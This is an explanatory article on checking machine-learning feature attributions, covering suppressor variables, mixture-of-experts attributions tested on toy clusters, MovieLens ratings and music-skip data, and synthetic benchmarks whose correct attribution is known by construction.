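# Checking attributions when the correct answer is known only on synthetic data

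## What an attribution claims and when it is correct

In machine learning, an attribution is a statement of how much each input feature, training example or model component contributed to a given output. A feature is a quantity the model takes in, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's income. Engineers use attributions to find faults in models, and lenders and hospitals use them to justify decisions. An attribution can be wrong, and it is harder to check than a prediction because there is no eventual outcome to compare it with.

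Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula 0.5 × income − 2 × missed payments, with income in thousands. The average applicant earns 50 and has missed one payment, which gives a score of 23. Another applicant earns 40, has missed three payments and scores 14. We can divide the 9-point shortfall between the two features by multiplying each weight by the applicant's difference from the average, which gives −5 for income and −4 for missed payments. Even with a formula this simple, the attributions depend on whom we compare the applicant with. If we instead use someone with no income and no missed payments, the same applicant gets +20 for income and −6 for missed payments. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define a feature attribution method as a mapping that takes an input and a model and returns one number per feature. They add that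 researchers still don't agree on what makes such numbers correct.

An output can be attributed to features, training examples or components of the model, as Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Attribution to training examples is about how the output would differ if the model had never seen a certain example, and the most direct way to find out is to retrain the model without it. Attribution to components is about how the output depends on a part of the model, such as a neuron or a layer, which a researcher can test by disturbing that part and observing the output.

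A mixture of experts is a model whose components include several sub-networks, called experts. It combines their outputs using weights that depend on the input. An expert's weight on a given input is its selection weight, and the expert with the largest weight is the selected expert. The model produces these weights every time it runs, and they look like a component attribution.

That makes it different from most models people apply attribution methods to. A post-hoc method derives an attribution from a finished model by changing inputs or computing gradients. The alternative is to build a model that outputs an attribution along with its prediction, or one simple enough for anyone to read, like the bank's formula. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that built-in attributions still need checking, even for linear models, because the same weights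 can mean quite different things depending on how the features relate to one another in the data.

### Truth about the data and truth about the model

An attribution can be correct about the data, by identifying which features carry information about the label (the quantity to be predicted) in the process that generated the data, or about the model, by identifying which features the trained model uses, whether or not it should use them. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make the same distinction and judge correctness by what the model uses. A known answer, or ground truth, is the correct attribution about either the data or the model, fixed by how someone built a test or measured by direct intervention.

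Readers often interpret attributions as evidence about the data rather than the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos et al., 2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that used two popular post-hoc methods, SHAP and LIME, and found this interpretation in about 42.5% of them.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give an example in which attributions that are true to the model differ from those that are true to the data. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey records of 25,535 people. Then they computed Shapley values, which credit a feature with the average change in the expected output when its value becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known. The result depends on how the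 features not yet known are filled in. The marginal version draws their values from the whole population, while the conditional version uses values that fit the features already known. Body mass index, which the model did not use, got no credit under the marginal version but clear credit under the conditional one, because it is correlated with features the model did use.

### The suppressor example

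The opposite case, a feature that the model uses and that carries no information about the label on its own, has caused more argument. Take a label y that is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and random noise n that has nothing to do with y. The model sees two features:

x1 = y + n  
x2 = n

The model f = x1 − x2 predicts y exactly because the noise cancels. If y = 1 and n = 5, then x1 = 6, x2 = 5 and the output is 1. The feature x2 is pure noise, so guessing y from it alone succeeds only half the time, but the model needs it to remove the noise from x1. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

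Suppressors can arise in practice. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the blood pressure reading. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) point out in *XAI-TRIS* that a patch of background in a photograph can show the general lighting, which a model can use to correct the brightness of the object it has to recognise.

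Haufe and colleagues hold that x2 does not deserve credit. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They base this on how people interpret attributions. A doctor who sees age highlighted will conclude that age bears on the disease. An auditor who finds weight on a protected attribute in a hiring model will suspect discrimination, even though the model may be using the attribute to remove its influence from another feature.

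In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) simulate a case where such an interpretation goes wrong. A patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Diabetes adds 40 to the glucose reading and an average breakfast adds 24. For a given glucose reading, diabetes is less likely if the breakfast was large, because the food already explains the high value. Conditional Shapley values therefore give carbohydrates a negative contribution, and someone who took this as an effect on health would recommend a bigger breakfast.

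Others want an attribution to show what the model uses. Chen and colleagues consider this the best choice for most applications. They trained a model to predict loan default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the features to their average one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal Shapley values, which give credit only to features the model uses, than with conditional ones. A rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision needs the marginal ranking. The same concern applies to f. If the sensor that measures x2 breaks, the predictions fail too, and an engineer who relied on an attribution of zero for x2 would not have expected it.

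Much of the dispute is about what it means to change x2. If the noise itself changes, x1 and x2 change together and the output of f stays the same. Haufe and colleagues rely on this when they question whether a model that only cancels a feature "uses" it. If someone edits only the entry for x2, the output changes by the full amount of the edit. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reports an argument for this second reading, which is that when the goal is to explain the algorithm, its inputs are distinct from the real-world features, and one may change the inputs separately.

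The association requirement can also exclude features that determine the label only in combination. If two independent features are each 1 or −1 with equal probability and the label is their product, neither feature alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it. For this reason, Martin and Haufe accept that looking at one feature at a time is not enough, and Clark and colleagues widen the requirement to include features tied to the label by construction.

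"Carries information about the label" has more than one meaning. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant, and x2 is irrelevant in some but not others. It is marginally irrelevant because it is independent of y, and causally irrelevant because changing it does not change y. But it is conditionally relevant because it adds information about y once x1 is known, relevant to predictive risk because the best possible model without it makes larger errors, and functionally relevant because f changes when x2 does. Haufe and colleagues use the marginal sense when they discuss the data. This report also uses it for the truth about the data, except where features carry information only in combination, as in the product example. In the marginal sense, x2 is irrelevant in the data, although the model relies on it heavily.

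Neither camp is wrong as long as it says which question it is answering. Haufe and colleagues themselves write that no single explanation can serve regulators, physicians and developers at once. But it is a mistake to score a method designed to answer one question against the known answer to the other.

### Equally good models, different quantities

The truth about the model is specific to that model and can differ for another model with the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) formalizes the idea by defining a Rashomon set as all models in a given class whose expected loss is at most a chosen margin above that of a reference model.

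Wang and colleagues measured how much attributions vary inside such a set. For each of 81 simulated datasets, they took the ten best models, all within 3% of one another in test accuracy, and ranked the features for each model by Shapley value. On average, a feature's rank varied by about a tenth of the number of features, but some features varied far more. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. Correlation can explain this variation, because a model can use either of two features that carry nearly the same information.

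Disagreement among the ten models is a useful warning that their ranking of features may be inaccurate. For SHAP, the correlation between agreement on the ranking and its accuracy was 0.79. The correlation was only 0.33 for the direction of each feature's effect, so agreement is weak evidence that an attribution has the sign right.

A planted feature is one that a test designer puts into a dataset so that the label depends on it in a known way. The designer still cannot be sure that the trained model uses the feature, particularly if a second one would predict the label as well. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this about their own benchmark, where a model that relies on only some of the informative pixels has to count as equally correct.

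Even for a fixed model, an attribution can measure different quantities. The table applies four methods to f at the input x1 = 6, x2 = 5, taking n to be Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses all four on a more general version of the example.

| Method | Quantity it computes | x1 | x2 |
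|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit of change in the feature | 1 | −1 |
| Marginal Shapley value | Average change in expected output when the feature becomes known, with unknown features filled in from the whole population | 6 | −5 |
| Conditional Shapley value | The same, with unknown features filled in to fit the known ones | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Linear pattern | Covariance of the feature with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

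Every row is computed correctly. The two Shapley rows both add up to the output of 1, yet they give x2 different signs. The conditional version takes the data into account but still does not give x2 the zero that Haufe and colleagues ask for. Of the four rows, only the linear pattern does. Keeping only the top-ranked features does not help either, because Wilming and colleagues can construct cases in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature.

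Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the question of which of two disagreeing methods is correct is usually ill-posed. We can call a method correct or incorrect only once we specify the quantity it should estimate. Even then, the method can fail by estimating that quantity badly or by estimating a different one.

### Why real data has no known answer

In the suppressor example, both truths are known because the formulas for the data and the model are given. With film ratings or medical scans, nobody knows the process that generated the data. The model's owner can see all of its millions of weights, but can't read the reasons for its output from them.

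To measure a feature's effect, one can remove it and see how the output changes. Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so the feature has to be replaced, perhaps with a grey patch or an average value. This usually produces an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in training, on which the model's behaviour is unpredictable. It happens even in the suppressor example, where x1 and x2 always differ by exactly 1 in the real data. Setting x2 to zero gives the pair (6, 0), which never occurs, and f returns 6, a value it never gives on real data. Because f is a formula, its output at (6, 0) can be predicted, but a neural network trained on the same pairs could do almost anything there.

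The same difficulty arises with text. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) notes that when deleting words changes a model's output, it is unclear whether the change reflects how informative the words were or how badly the model handles broken sentences. One remedy is to train the model on broken inputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) added to each training batch a copy of every input with most of its words removed at random, which made the models much more robust to such inputs. But the measurements then describe the retrained model, which may not use the same features as the original.

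Human judgement cannot replace a known correct answer. An expert can mark the part of a scan that ought to matter, but as Haufe and colleagues observe, a model may rely on a real pattern that no expert knows about. The expert would then reject a correct attribution.

Researchers therefore plant features in synthetic data, where they can know the answer, and use proxy checks on real data. A proxy check needs no known answer and measures something expected to go with correctness. One such check measures spread, or diversity, which is how much the attributions or the selected experts vary over a dataset. Low spread can reveal collapse, where a method gives nearly the same attribution, or selects the same expert, for every input. A removal test deletes or replaces the features that an attribution ranks as important and measures the effect on the model's output, but it has the off-distribution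 problem just described. A randomisation test scrambles the model's weights or the training labels and checks whether the attributions change, as they should if they depend on what the model has learned.

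## A worked case with a toy task, film ratings and music skips

In *Making Neural Networks Interpretable with Attribution*, Afchar and Hennequin (2020) checked one attribution method on synthetic data, where they knew what attribution to expect, and then on film ratings and music sessions, where they did not. Both worked at the music streaming service Deezer and wanted to understand why listeners skip songs. A skip may mean that the listener dislikes the song, but people also skip songs they like because the moment is wrong, because they want a particular track, or by accident. They skip their favourites almost as often as other songs, so a service that counts every skip as dislike will misjudge its listeners' tastes. If an attribution shows that a skip was predicted from the listener's recent behaviour and not from the music, the service can disregard that skip.

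The attributions come from the model itself, a mixture of experts in which each expert receives only a fixed subset of the input features. When one expert has most of the selection weight, the prediction depends mainly on the features in its subset. The selection weights therefore attribute the output to subsets of features as well as to experts, but not to individual features within a subset.

### How the experts share a prediction

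The designer first sorts the features into groups, such as the listener's past actions and the properties of the songs, and then decides which combinations of groups get an expert. Afchar and Hennequin use a handful of combinations that a person can understand, because even 20 features have about a million subsets, too many to give each one an expert.

The method predicts yes-or-no labels. Each expert produces a number F between −1 and 1, and (F + 1)/2 is its predicted probability that the label is 1. The expert's confidence g is the absolute value of F. For example, an F of 0.9 gives a probability of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.9, while an F of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.

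An expert's selection weight is its own confidence multiplied by (1 − g) for every expert whose subset lies inside its own. With one expert on X1, one on X2 and one on both features, the weights are:

weight 1 = g1  
weight 2 = g2  
weight 3 = g3 × (1 − g1) × (1 − g2)

The model divides each weight by the sum of the three and uses the resulting shares to average the experts' predictions. Suppose the confidences are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95. The third weight is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.076, and the shares are about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06. The expert on both features is the most confident but gets the least weight, because the expert on X1 is already confident. If the first and third experts favour label 1 and the second favours label 0, the three experts' probabilities of label 1 are 0.95, 0.4 and 0.975, and the model's output is 0.86. On another input the confidences might be 0.05, 0.1 and 0.95. The shares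 are then about 0.05, 0.10 and 0.84, and the expert on both features is selected.

All the experts train together, using a variant of the expectation-maximisation algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first step computes every expert's selection weight on each training example. The second adjusts each expert to reduce its prediction errors, weighting each example by the expert's selection weight on it. A larger expert therefore learns mostly from examples on which the smaller ones have low confidence.

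The training penalty is cross-entropy, which is smallest when an expert's predicted probability matches the frequency of the label. If 70% of the examples with the same values on an expert's features have label 1, its best prediction is a probability of 0.7, which gives an F and a confidence of 0.4. If the labels are split evenly, its best confidence is 0. A well-trained expert's confidence therefore reflects how far its features determine the label.

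In practice the experts are parts of one network. Afchar and Hennequin fix at zero every connection that would carry a feature to an expert that should not have it. A larger expert can reuse a smaller one's intermediate results because it also has the smaller one's features, but its errors are blocked from changing the smaller expert during training. The design also works for a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and Afchar and Hennequin used one for the music data.

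### The toy tasks

Afchar and Hennequin describe two toy tasks with two features, in which the data points form clusters and every point in a cluster has the same label. The table gives invented coordinates for a layout with the properties they describe. The first task has only the four central clusters, and the second adds the four outer ones.

| Clusters with label 1 | Clusters with label 0 | Expected expert |
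|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | X1 only |
| (0, 2) | (0, −2) | X2 only |
| (3, 3) and (−3, −3) | (3, −3) and (−3, 3) | X1 and X2 |

The expert on X1 can separate the clusters at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). It cannot separate (0, 2) from (0, −2), because X1 is 0 in both and their labels differ, so its confidence there should be close to 0. The expert on X2 can separate the second pair but not the first. Only an expert with both features can classify the outer clusters correctly, because neither feature alone separates their labels. For example, X1 is 3 in two of them, one with each label.

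The experiment used the second task, with points drawn from eight bell-shaped clusters. A small network with three experts, each with two hidden layers of 16 units, was trained for a few minutes. It misclassified only a few points, at the edges of clusters. As expected, the selection weights assigned the central clusters to the single-feature experts and the outer ones to the joint expert.

The evidence for this match is a set of plots coloured by which expert has the most weight in each part of the plane. Afchar and Hennequin did not report an attribution score, such as the proportion of points at which the selected expert was the expected one, or try another attribution method on the same task. On a problem this simple, the plots are probably enough to rule out a gross failure, but they don't show whether the attribution was correct at 90% or 99% of the points, or whether its errors coincided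 with the classification errors.

### The smallest sufficient subset

Afchar and Hennequin point out that a single expert using both features could solve either toy task. A model that always selected that expert would classify just as well, but it would attribute every prediction to both features. To call that attribution wrong for the central clusters, they need a rule that prefers the smallest set of features sufficient for a correct prediction in that part of the data.

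Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2021) later stated the rule exactly in *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*. A subset of features is sufficient for a data point if all points with the same values on those features have the same label. The correct attribution is the sufficient subset with the fewest features. In the layout above, every point with X1 = 2 has label 1, so X1 is sufficient for those points and X2 is superfluous.

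This choice matters in the suppressor example, where x1 is the label plus noise and x2 is the noise alone. Neither feature is sufficient, but together they determine the label, so the rule selects both. For the example's input, x1 = 6 and x2 = 5, ideal experts on x1, x2 and both features would have confidences of about 0.24, 0 and 1, and the joint expert would get 76% of the weight. Haufe and colleagues would mark this attribution as wrong because they want x2 to receive no importance.

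The rule can also give more than one answer. Suppose the label is 1 when two yes-or-no features are both 1, and 0 otherwise. When both are 0, either is enough to show that the label is 0, so there are two smallest sufficient subsets. If the four inputs are equally common, two ideal single-feature experts would split the weight evenly, and small random differences in training would decide which one counts as selected. For such cases, *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) proposes scoring each feature by the proportion of abductive explanations that contain it. An abductive explanation is a sufficient subset that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed. In this example, each feature would score one half when both are 0, and 1 when both are 1.

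This doesn't make the rule a bad one. Sarpong and Commey argue that when an attribution depends on a reference input the researcher chose, this is a fault only if the researcher hides the choice or presents the result as the only valid one. We can apply the same standard here, and Afchar and Hennequin state their preference for small subsets. But they also built that preference into the model, which affects what their toy test can establish. The factors (1 − g) reduce the weight of a larger expert whenever a smaller one inside it is confident, so the rule that defines the known answer is nearly the same as the formula that produces the attribution.

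The toy task tests whether training works. Training could have failed if the experts had stayed confident about clusters they couldn't separate, or if the joint expert had taken over before the smaller ones had learned anything, but neither happened. The task does not test whether the smallest subsets are the right thing to look for, and it leaves out most of what makes real data hard. Because it has only two features, three experts cover every non-empty subset, including the correct one. If there were dozens of features and eight experts, the correct subset might not have an expert. The toy task also has no redundant features that could replace one another.

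Noise matters too, because the model applies the rule only loosely. Suppose an expert on one feature is right 80% of the time on some kind of input, which gives it a confidence of 0.6. A larger expert that includes this feature is always right, so its confidence is 1. Their weights are 0.6 and 1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.4, so the model selects the smaller expert even though its feature is not sufficient. With only these two experts, the model selects the smaller one whenever it is right more than 75% of the time. This problem cannot appear in the toy clusters, because a feature there either determines the label or leaves it at about even odds.

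Afchar and colleagues later reported the missing score, but only for the selection formula. They generated 1,000 tasks with between 2 and 11 features, in which the smallest sufficient subset could contain any number of features but was always unique. They gave the formula the exact probability of the label for every subset instead of training experts. It returned the correct subset 79.7% of the time. On 1,000 easier tasks, where one feature was always sufficient, it was correct every time. So even with perfect experts, the formula failed in about a fifth of the harder cases, where the clusters overlapped and no subset determined the label exactly.

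### Film ratings

For the first test on real data, Afchar and Hennequin used MovieLens 1M, a public collection of one million ratings that about 6,000 people gave to about 4,000 films. They ignored the scores and predicted only whether a user had rated a film.

Recommendation systems have two main sources of information. A content-based system uses descriptions, in this case the user's age range, gender and occupation, and the film's year and genres. Collaborative filtering uses patterns in who watched what to learn a vector, or list of numbers, for each user and film. These vectors usually predict better than descriptions but have no readable meaning. Afchar and Hennequin combined the two sources in four experts.

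| Expert | Inputs | What its selection suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Descriptions of user and film | This type of viewer watches this type of film |
| 2 | The same, plus the user's learned vector | This user watches this type of film |
| 3 | The same as expert 1, plus the film's learned vector | This film suits this type of viewer |
| 4 | Descriptions and both learned vectors | The match is specific to this user and this film |

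To measure accuracy, they held out one film per user, mixed it with 100 random films the user had not rated, and had the model rank all 101. The hit rate is the share of users whose held-out film landed in the top ten, which would be about 0.10 for a random order. The mixture of experts reached 0.678, compared with 0.715 for an ordinary network of the same design and 0.386 for a content-only model, which used descriptions alone.

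They had no known answer to compare the attributions with, so they measured how often the model selected each expert on the test data, which they call "a simple proxy". The model selected one of the first three experts for 66% of the items and expert 4, the full collaborative-filtering expert, for the other 34%. As a sanity check, they say the attributions should be relatively diverse and not collapse onto a single expert, and the model passed.

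They also noted that the model rarely selected expert 1, which fits the content-only model's poor hit rate. This is better evidence than the diversity, because it compares the selection with a separate model's performance. There is no such comparison for experts 2 and 3. A model limited to expert 2's inputs, for example, would show how well a model can perform with the user's vector but without the film's.

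Afchar and Hennequin treat the 66% as the share of recommendations that a person can interpret, since the selected expert describes the user, the film or both in general terms. The selection formula may inflate this figure. Expert 4's subset contains the subsets of the other three experts, so the formula multiplies expert 4's confidence by three factors that can only reduce it. If the first three experts each had a confidence of 0.3 and expert 4 had 0.9, expert 4 would receive only about 30% of the weight. Some recommendations that the model assigns to an expert with a smaller subset may therefore depend heavily on both learned vectors.

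### Music skips

Afchar and Hennequin then turned to predicting skips, using two sets of listening data. One is public and has about 150 million Spotify sessions, each 10 to 20 songs long. The other is private and has 10 million Deezer sessions, along with information about the listeners, such as their favourite songs and how often they usually skip. The model is given the first half of a session, including what the listener did, and must predict which songs the listener skipped in the second half. For the second half of a Spotify session, it has only information about the songs.

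The Spotify model had 8 experts and the Deezer model had 10. For comparison, Afchar and Hennequin trained an ordinary Transformer on each dataset and tried two rules that need no training. One repeats the listener's last known action, skip or no skip, for every remaining song. The other uses the average of the first half. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for all songs in the second half and for the first song of that half alone.

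| Model | Spotify, all songs | Spotify, first song | Deezer, all songs | Deezer, first song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Average of first half | 61.7 | 66.3 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Repeat last action | 63.0 | 74.2 | 69.0 | 77.9 |
| Mixture of experts | 70.9 | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.4 |
| Ordinary Transformer | 72.2 | 80.0 | 78.9 | 83.4 |

The mixture of experts scored only about one percentage point below the ordinary Transformer. On both datasets, its selections were heavily skewed towards the simplest expert, whose input is the listener's actions in the first half. Afchar and Hennequin concluded that most skips continue a pattern of behaviour and have little to do with the music. Someone who has just skipped a song is probably still holding their phone and likely to skip again, but after putting it away they will let even an unwanted song play.

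The rule that repeats the last action independently supports this conclusion, since it uses no experts or attribution. On the first Spotify song it was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the full Transformer, which had all the available information. The support is weaker for the rest of the session. Over all songs the rule was right 63.0% of the time and the Transformer 72.2%, so a good deal of what can be predicted about later songs must come from something else, perhaps earlier actions or the songs themselves.

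The amount of skew also depends on the selection formula. If a small expert is right 74% of the time and a larger one containing it is right 80% of the time, their confidences are 0.48 and 0.6. The weights are then 0.48 and 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.31, so the model selects the small expert although the larger one predicts better. Afchar and Hennequin mention that F squared also worked well as the confidence when making predictions. With that version, the weights become 0.23 and 0.28, and the model selects the larger expert. Real confidences vary from song to song, but two versions that predict about equally well could explain quite differently why people skip.

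Meggetto, Revie and colleagues (2023), in *Why People Skip Music?*, studied the same Spotify data with a model based on reinforcement learning. After they removed two features that reveal future information, the model predicted the first song correctly 77.3% of the time. They then removed one type of feature at a time, retraining the model each time. Removing all information about the songs made no difference. Removing the information on how playback started, such as whether the previous song had finished or the listener had pressed the forward button, lowered accuracy to 47.9%.

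This agrees with the idea that skips mostly follow from behaviour, but it seems to conflict with another result from Afchar and Hennequin. On Spotify, three experts that do not receive the earlier skips accounted for 25% of the skips, which Afchar and Hennequin took as a sign that those skips can be predicted from how well the songs fit together. Both results could be right, because an expert may predict a skip from the songs even if the listener's behaviour would have predicted it too, in which case removing the songs does not lower accuracy. The models also had different inputs, since the 2023 model's included how playback of each predicted song had started. An accuracy of 47.9% is slightly worse than guessing, so that model apparently learned very little from the remaining features, and the lack of effect from removing the songs may reflect the model's limits more than listeners' behaviour.

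Meggetto and colleagues first removed two features, the length of the session and how playback of the current song ended. With both included, their model's accuracy on the first song was 88.1%. Afchar and Hennequin withheld how the predicted songs ended, but their model could still infer the length of the session, because they cut each session exactly in half. An attribution to such a feature can be correct about the dataset but useless in a live service, where nobody knows in advance when a listener will stop.

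On Deezer, the second most selected expert used a measure of how often the listener had recently skipped the song. Afchar and Hennequin concluded that this measure is a better indicator of skips than whether the song is a favourite or how popular it is. Their conclusion assumes that how often an expert is selected reflects its importance, which needs separate evidence. They also show a single Deezer session in detail. The simplest expert dominates at the first predicted song, then quickly loses weight to more complex ones. When a Malaysian pop song appears among rock songs, the weight shifts to an expert on musical features. The example is plausible, but it is one session out of millions, and nobody knows why that listener skipped or did not skip.

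### A check with no way to fail

Afchar and Hennequin took the diversity of the selected experts on the film task as a sign that the attributions were sound, and the strong imbalance between experts on the music task as a discovery about listeners. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the opposite results would have been just as easy to explain. If the film model had selected expert 4 almost every time, they could have said that taste in films is personal. They could have explained even use of the music experts with their own remark that skips have many different causes.

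The only failure they name is collapse onto a single expert, and they do not say how much imbalance would count as collapse. Even a complete collapse might not be a failure, because if every skip followed from the listener's last action, a correct attribution would select the same expert for every song. A numerical measure of spread would make the comparison between films and music more precise, but we still would not know how much spread to expect.

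The smallest-sufficient-subset rule suggests a check that a method can fail even when the correct answer is unknown. Suppose a method attributes one prediction to X1 alone, at X1 = 2. If X1 is sufficient at that point, it is sufficient at every other point with X1 = 2, so the method should not attribute the predictions at those points to X2 or to both features. Afchar and colleagues ran this check on their 1,000 harder synthetic tasks, and the 2020 formula passed at 86.9% of the points. Across the methods they compared, the pass rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the accuracy of the attributions. But a method that attributed every prediction to all the features would always pass. The check also has few points to compare on real data with many continuous features, because few points share exactly the same values.

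## Building a task whose correct attribution is known

The eight-cluster task was small enough for Afchar and Hennequin to work out the expected expert for each cluster by hand. Larger tests need a more deliberate design. The table lists four designs, starting with the one that gives the least assurance about what the trained model uses.

| Design | What fixes the answer | Main cost | Typical failure |
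|---|---|---|---|
| Generate data from a formula | The formula | Little beyond training a model | The model learns something other than the formula |
| Alter natural data | An accuracy that only the planted feature makes possible | Scrambled labels, and a new model for each planted feature | The answer covers a region, not single features |
| Train on inputs with parts missing | The measured effect of removing a part | Software that can draw each input without any chosen part | Parts that can replace one another look unimportant |
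| Set the weights by hand or compile a program | The weights themselves | Manual design or special training | The model is unlike a trained one |

### Generating data from a formula

The easiest design is to draw features at random, compute the label from a formula, train a model on the result and compare its attributions with the formula. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) describes XAI-Bench, a library of such datasets. In its simplest setting, every pair of features has the same correlation and the label is a weighted sum with weights 0, 1, 2 and so on, so the first feature has no effect. In another setting, the order of the weights reverses when the features add up to a negative number, so the correct attribution differs between inputs. A third setting adds up nonlinear functions of single features, which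 Liu and colleagues adapted from the test data for L2X, a method that learns to select the informative features of each input.

Since the designer chose the distribution of the features, we can calculate the exact distribution of some features given the others. Take two normally distributed features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If the second feature equals 2, the first has mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². Conditional Shapley values require these conditional distributions, which we can only approximate on real data. Liu and colleagues compute the values for the trained model, so they are correct even if the model has not learned the formula. However, the computation covers every subset of features, and the number of subsets grows from 2,048 for 11 features to more than a billion for 30.

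Comparing attributions with the formula is much quicker, but it assumes that the model has learned the formula. Suppose the label is x1, and x2 has a correlation of 0.99 with x1. The best prediction from x2 alone is 0.99 × x2, which has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts the average. So a model could ignore x1, the planted feature, and still account for 98% of the variation in the label. With a correlation of 0.5, the error would be 0.75, which is large enough for the designer to notice.

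Correlation between features also affects the attribution methods' scores. On the linear data with independent features, most methods scored above 0.9 on a measure that compares attributions with the effect of replacing each feature. When the correlation was 0.99, LIME's score was as much as 90% lower. Part of this drop may come from the measure, because it replaces a feature with values that fit the other features. If the correlation is very high, this hardly changes the input, even for a feature the model relies on.

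Liu and colleagues also imitated real datasets. For one on wine quality, they copied the correlations among its 11 measurements and rated the synthetic wines with a nearest-neighbour model fitted to the real ones. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (maximum difference), the synthetic measurements differed from the real ones by 0.20 on average, and the ratings by 0.23. The drawback of this realism is that attributions can't be read from a nearest-neighbour model as they can from a formula, which leaves only the answers computed from the trained model.

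### When the model ignores what the designer planted

The main problem with this design is that a model can be perfectly accurate without using every feature the designer planted. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a dataset of two images, one per class. The first has a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge. The second has a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The designer would expect a correct attribution to highlight both objects in each image, and a network trained on the two images reached 100% training accuracy.

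They then made two versions of each image, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network classified both edge images correctly but only one of the two central images, which is no better than guessing. It had learned to use the objects at the edge and ignore those in the centre. A test that expected attributions to highlight both objects would have penalised a method that correctly highlighted only the edge object.

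The experiment used only two training images and four test images, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. The test images were also off-distribution, because the network had never seen an image with a single object. Still, the cause is general. Either object alone is enough to get every training label right, so adding more training images would not help if the two objects always appeared together.

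### Making the planted feature necessary

One remedy is to alter the data so that no model can be accurate without the planted feature. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) uses a model that detects cancer in X-rays to illustrate the problem. If a specialised cancer centre stamps the time on its images and a general hospital does not, the model may learn to look for the stamp. But it may instead rely on the medical signs, and then an attribution should not highlight the stamp.

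Earlier researchers had given pictures of dogs and birds backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and had assumed that the background was the correct attribution. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on that dataset and found that it was highly accurate when shown only the background, only the foreground, or both. Because the model could also classify the pictures from the foreground, the assumed attribution was wrong.

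In their own procedure for two classes, they first keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then alter the input according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image whose new label is positive. A model that does not use the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r.

Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of two bird species and r is 0.8. About 800 photographs keep their labels and about 200 get the wrong label. A model that recognises the birds perfectly will match about 80% of the new labels, while the watermark matches all of them. If a model reaches 97% accuracy on the new labels, it must be using the watermark. At r = 0.5 the birds carry no information about the new labels, and a model without the watermark can only guess.

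A model can exceed the bound by luck on a small test set. With r = 0.8 and 50 test images, a model that ignores the watermark has up to a 5% chance of getting 45 or more (90%) right. With 200 images, its chance of getting at least 90% right is below one in a thousand.

The choice of r also determines how precisely the correct answer is known. At r = 0.5, a nearly perfect model owes almost all its accuracy to the watermark, so almost all the attribution should fall there. At higher values the model can also use the birds, so a range of answers is acceptable. Zhou and colleagues derive the range from Shapley values. For a model with accuracy p, the planted feature's share should be at least (2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1). With p = 0.97 and r = 0.8, the minimum is 68%, so attributions of 70% and 95% would both be acceptable.

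The designer must also allow for a model that uses the absence of a feature. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can recognise a negative image by its empty top edge, and the correct attribution then highlights that edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count as correct the whole area in which any of the alterations could appear. This avoids marking such an attribution as wrong, but it does not identify which pixels in the area the model uses. Zhang and colleagues list this design among those that cannot guarantee what a network has learned. Their objection holds for features within the area, but the accuracy bound does guarantee that the model uses the area.

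Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image models in this way at r = 0.5, each with one of five alterations: a blur, a brightness change, a colour shift, random noise or a watermark. They analysed the 70% of models that exceeded 95% test accuracy. None of the five attribution methods they tried consistently placed nearly all the attribution in the altered area. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the attribution in areas that covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

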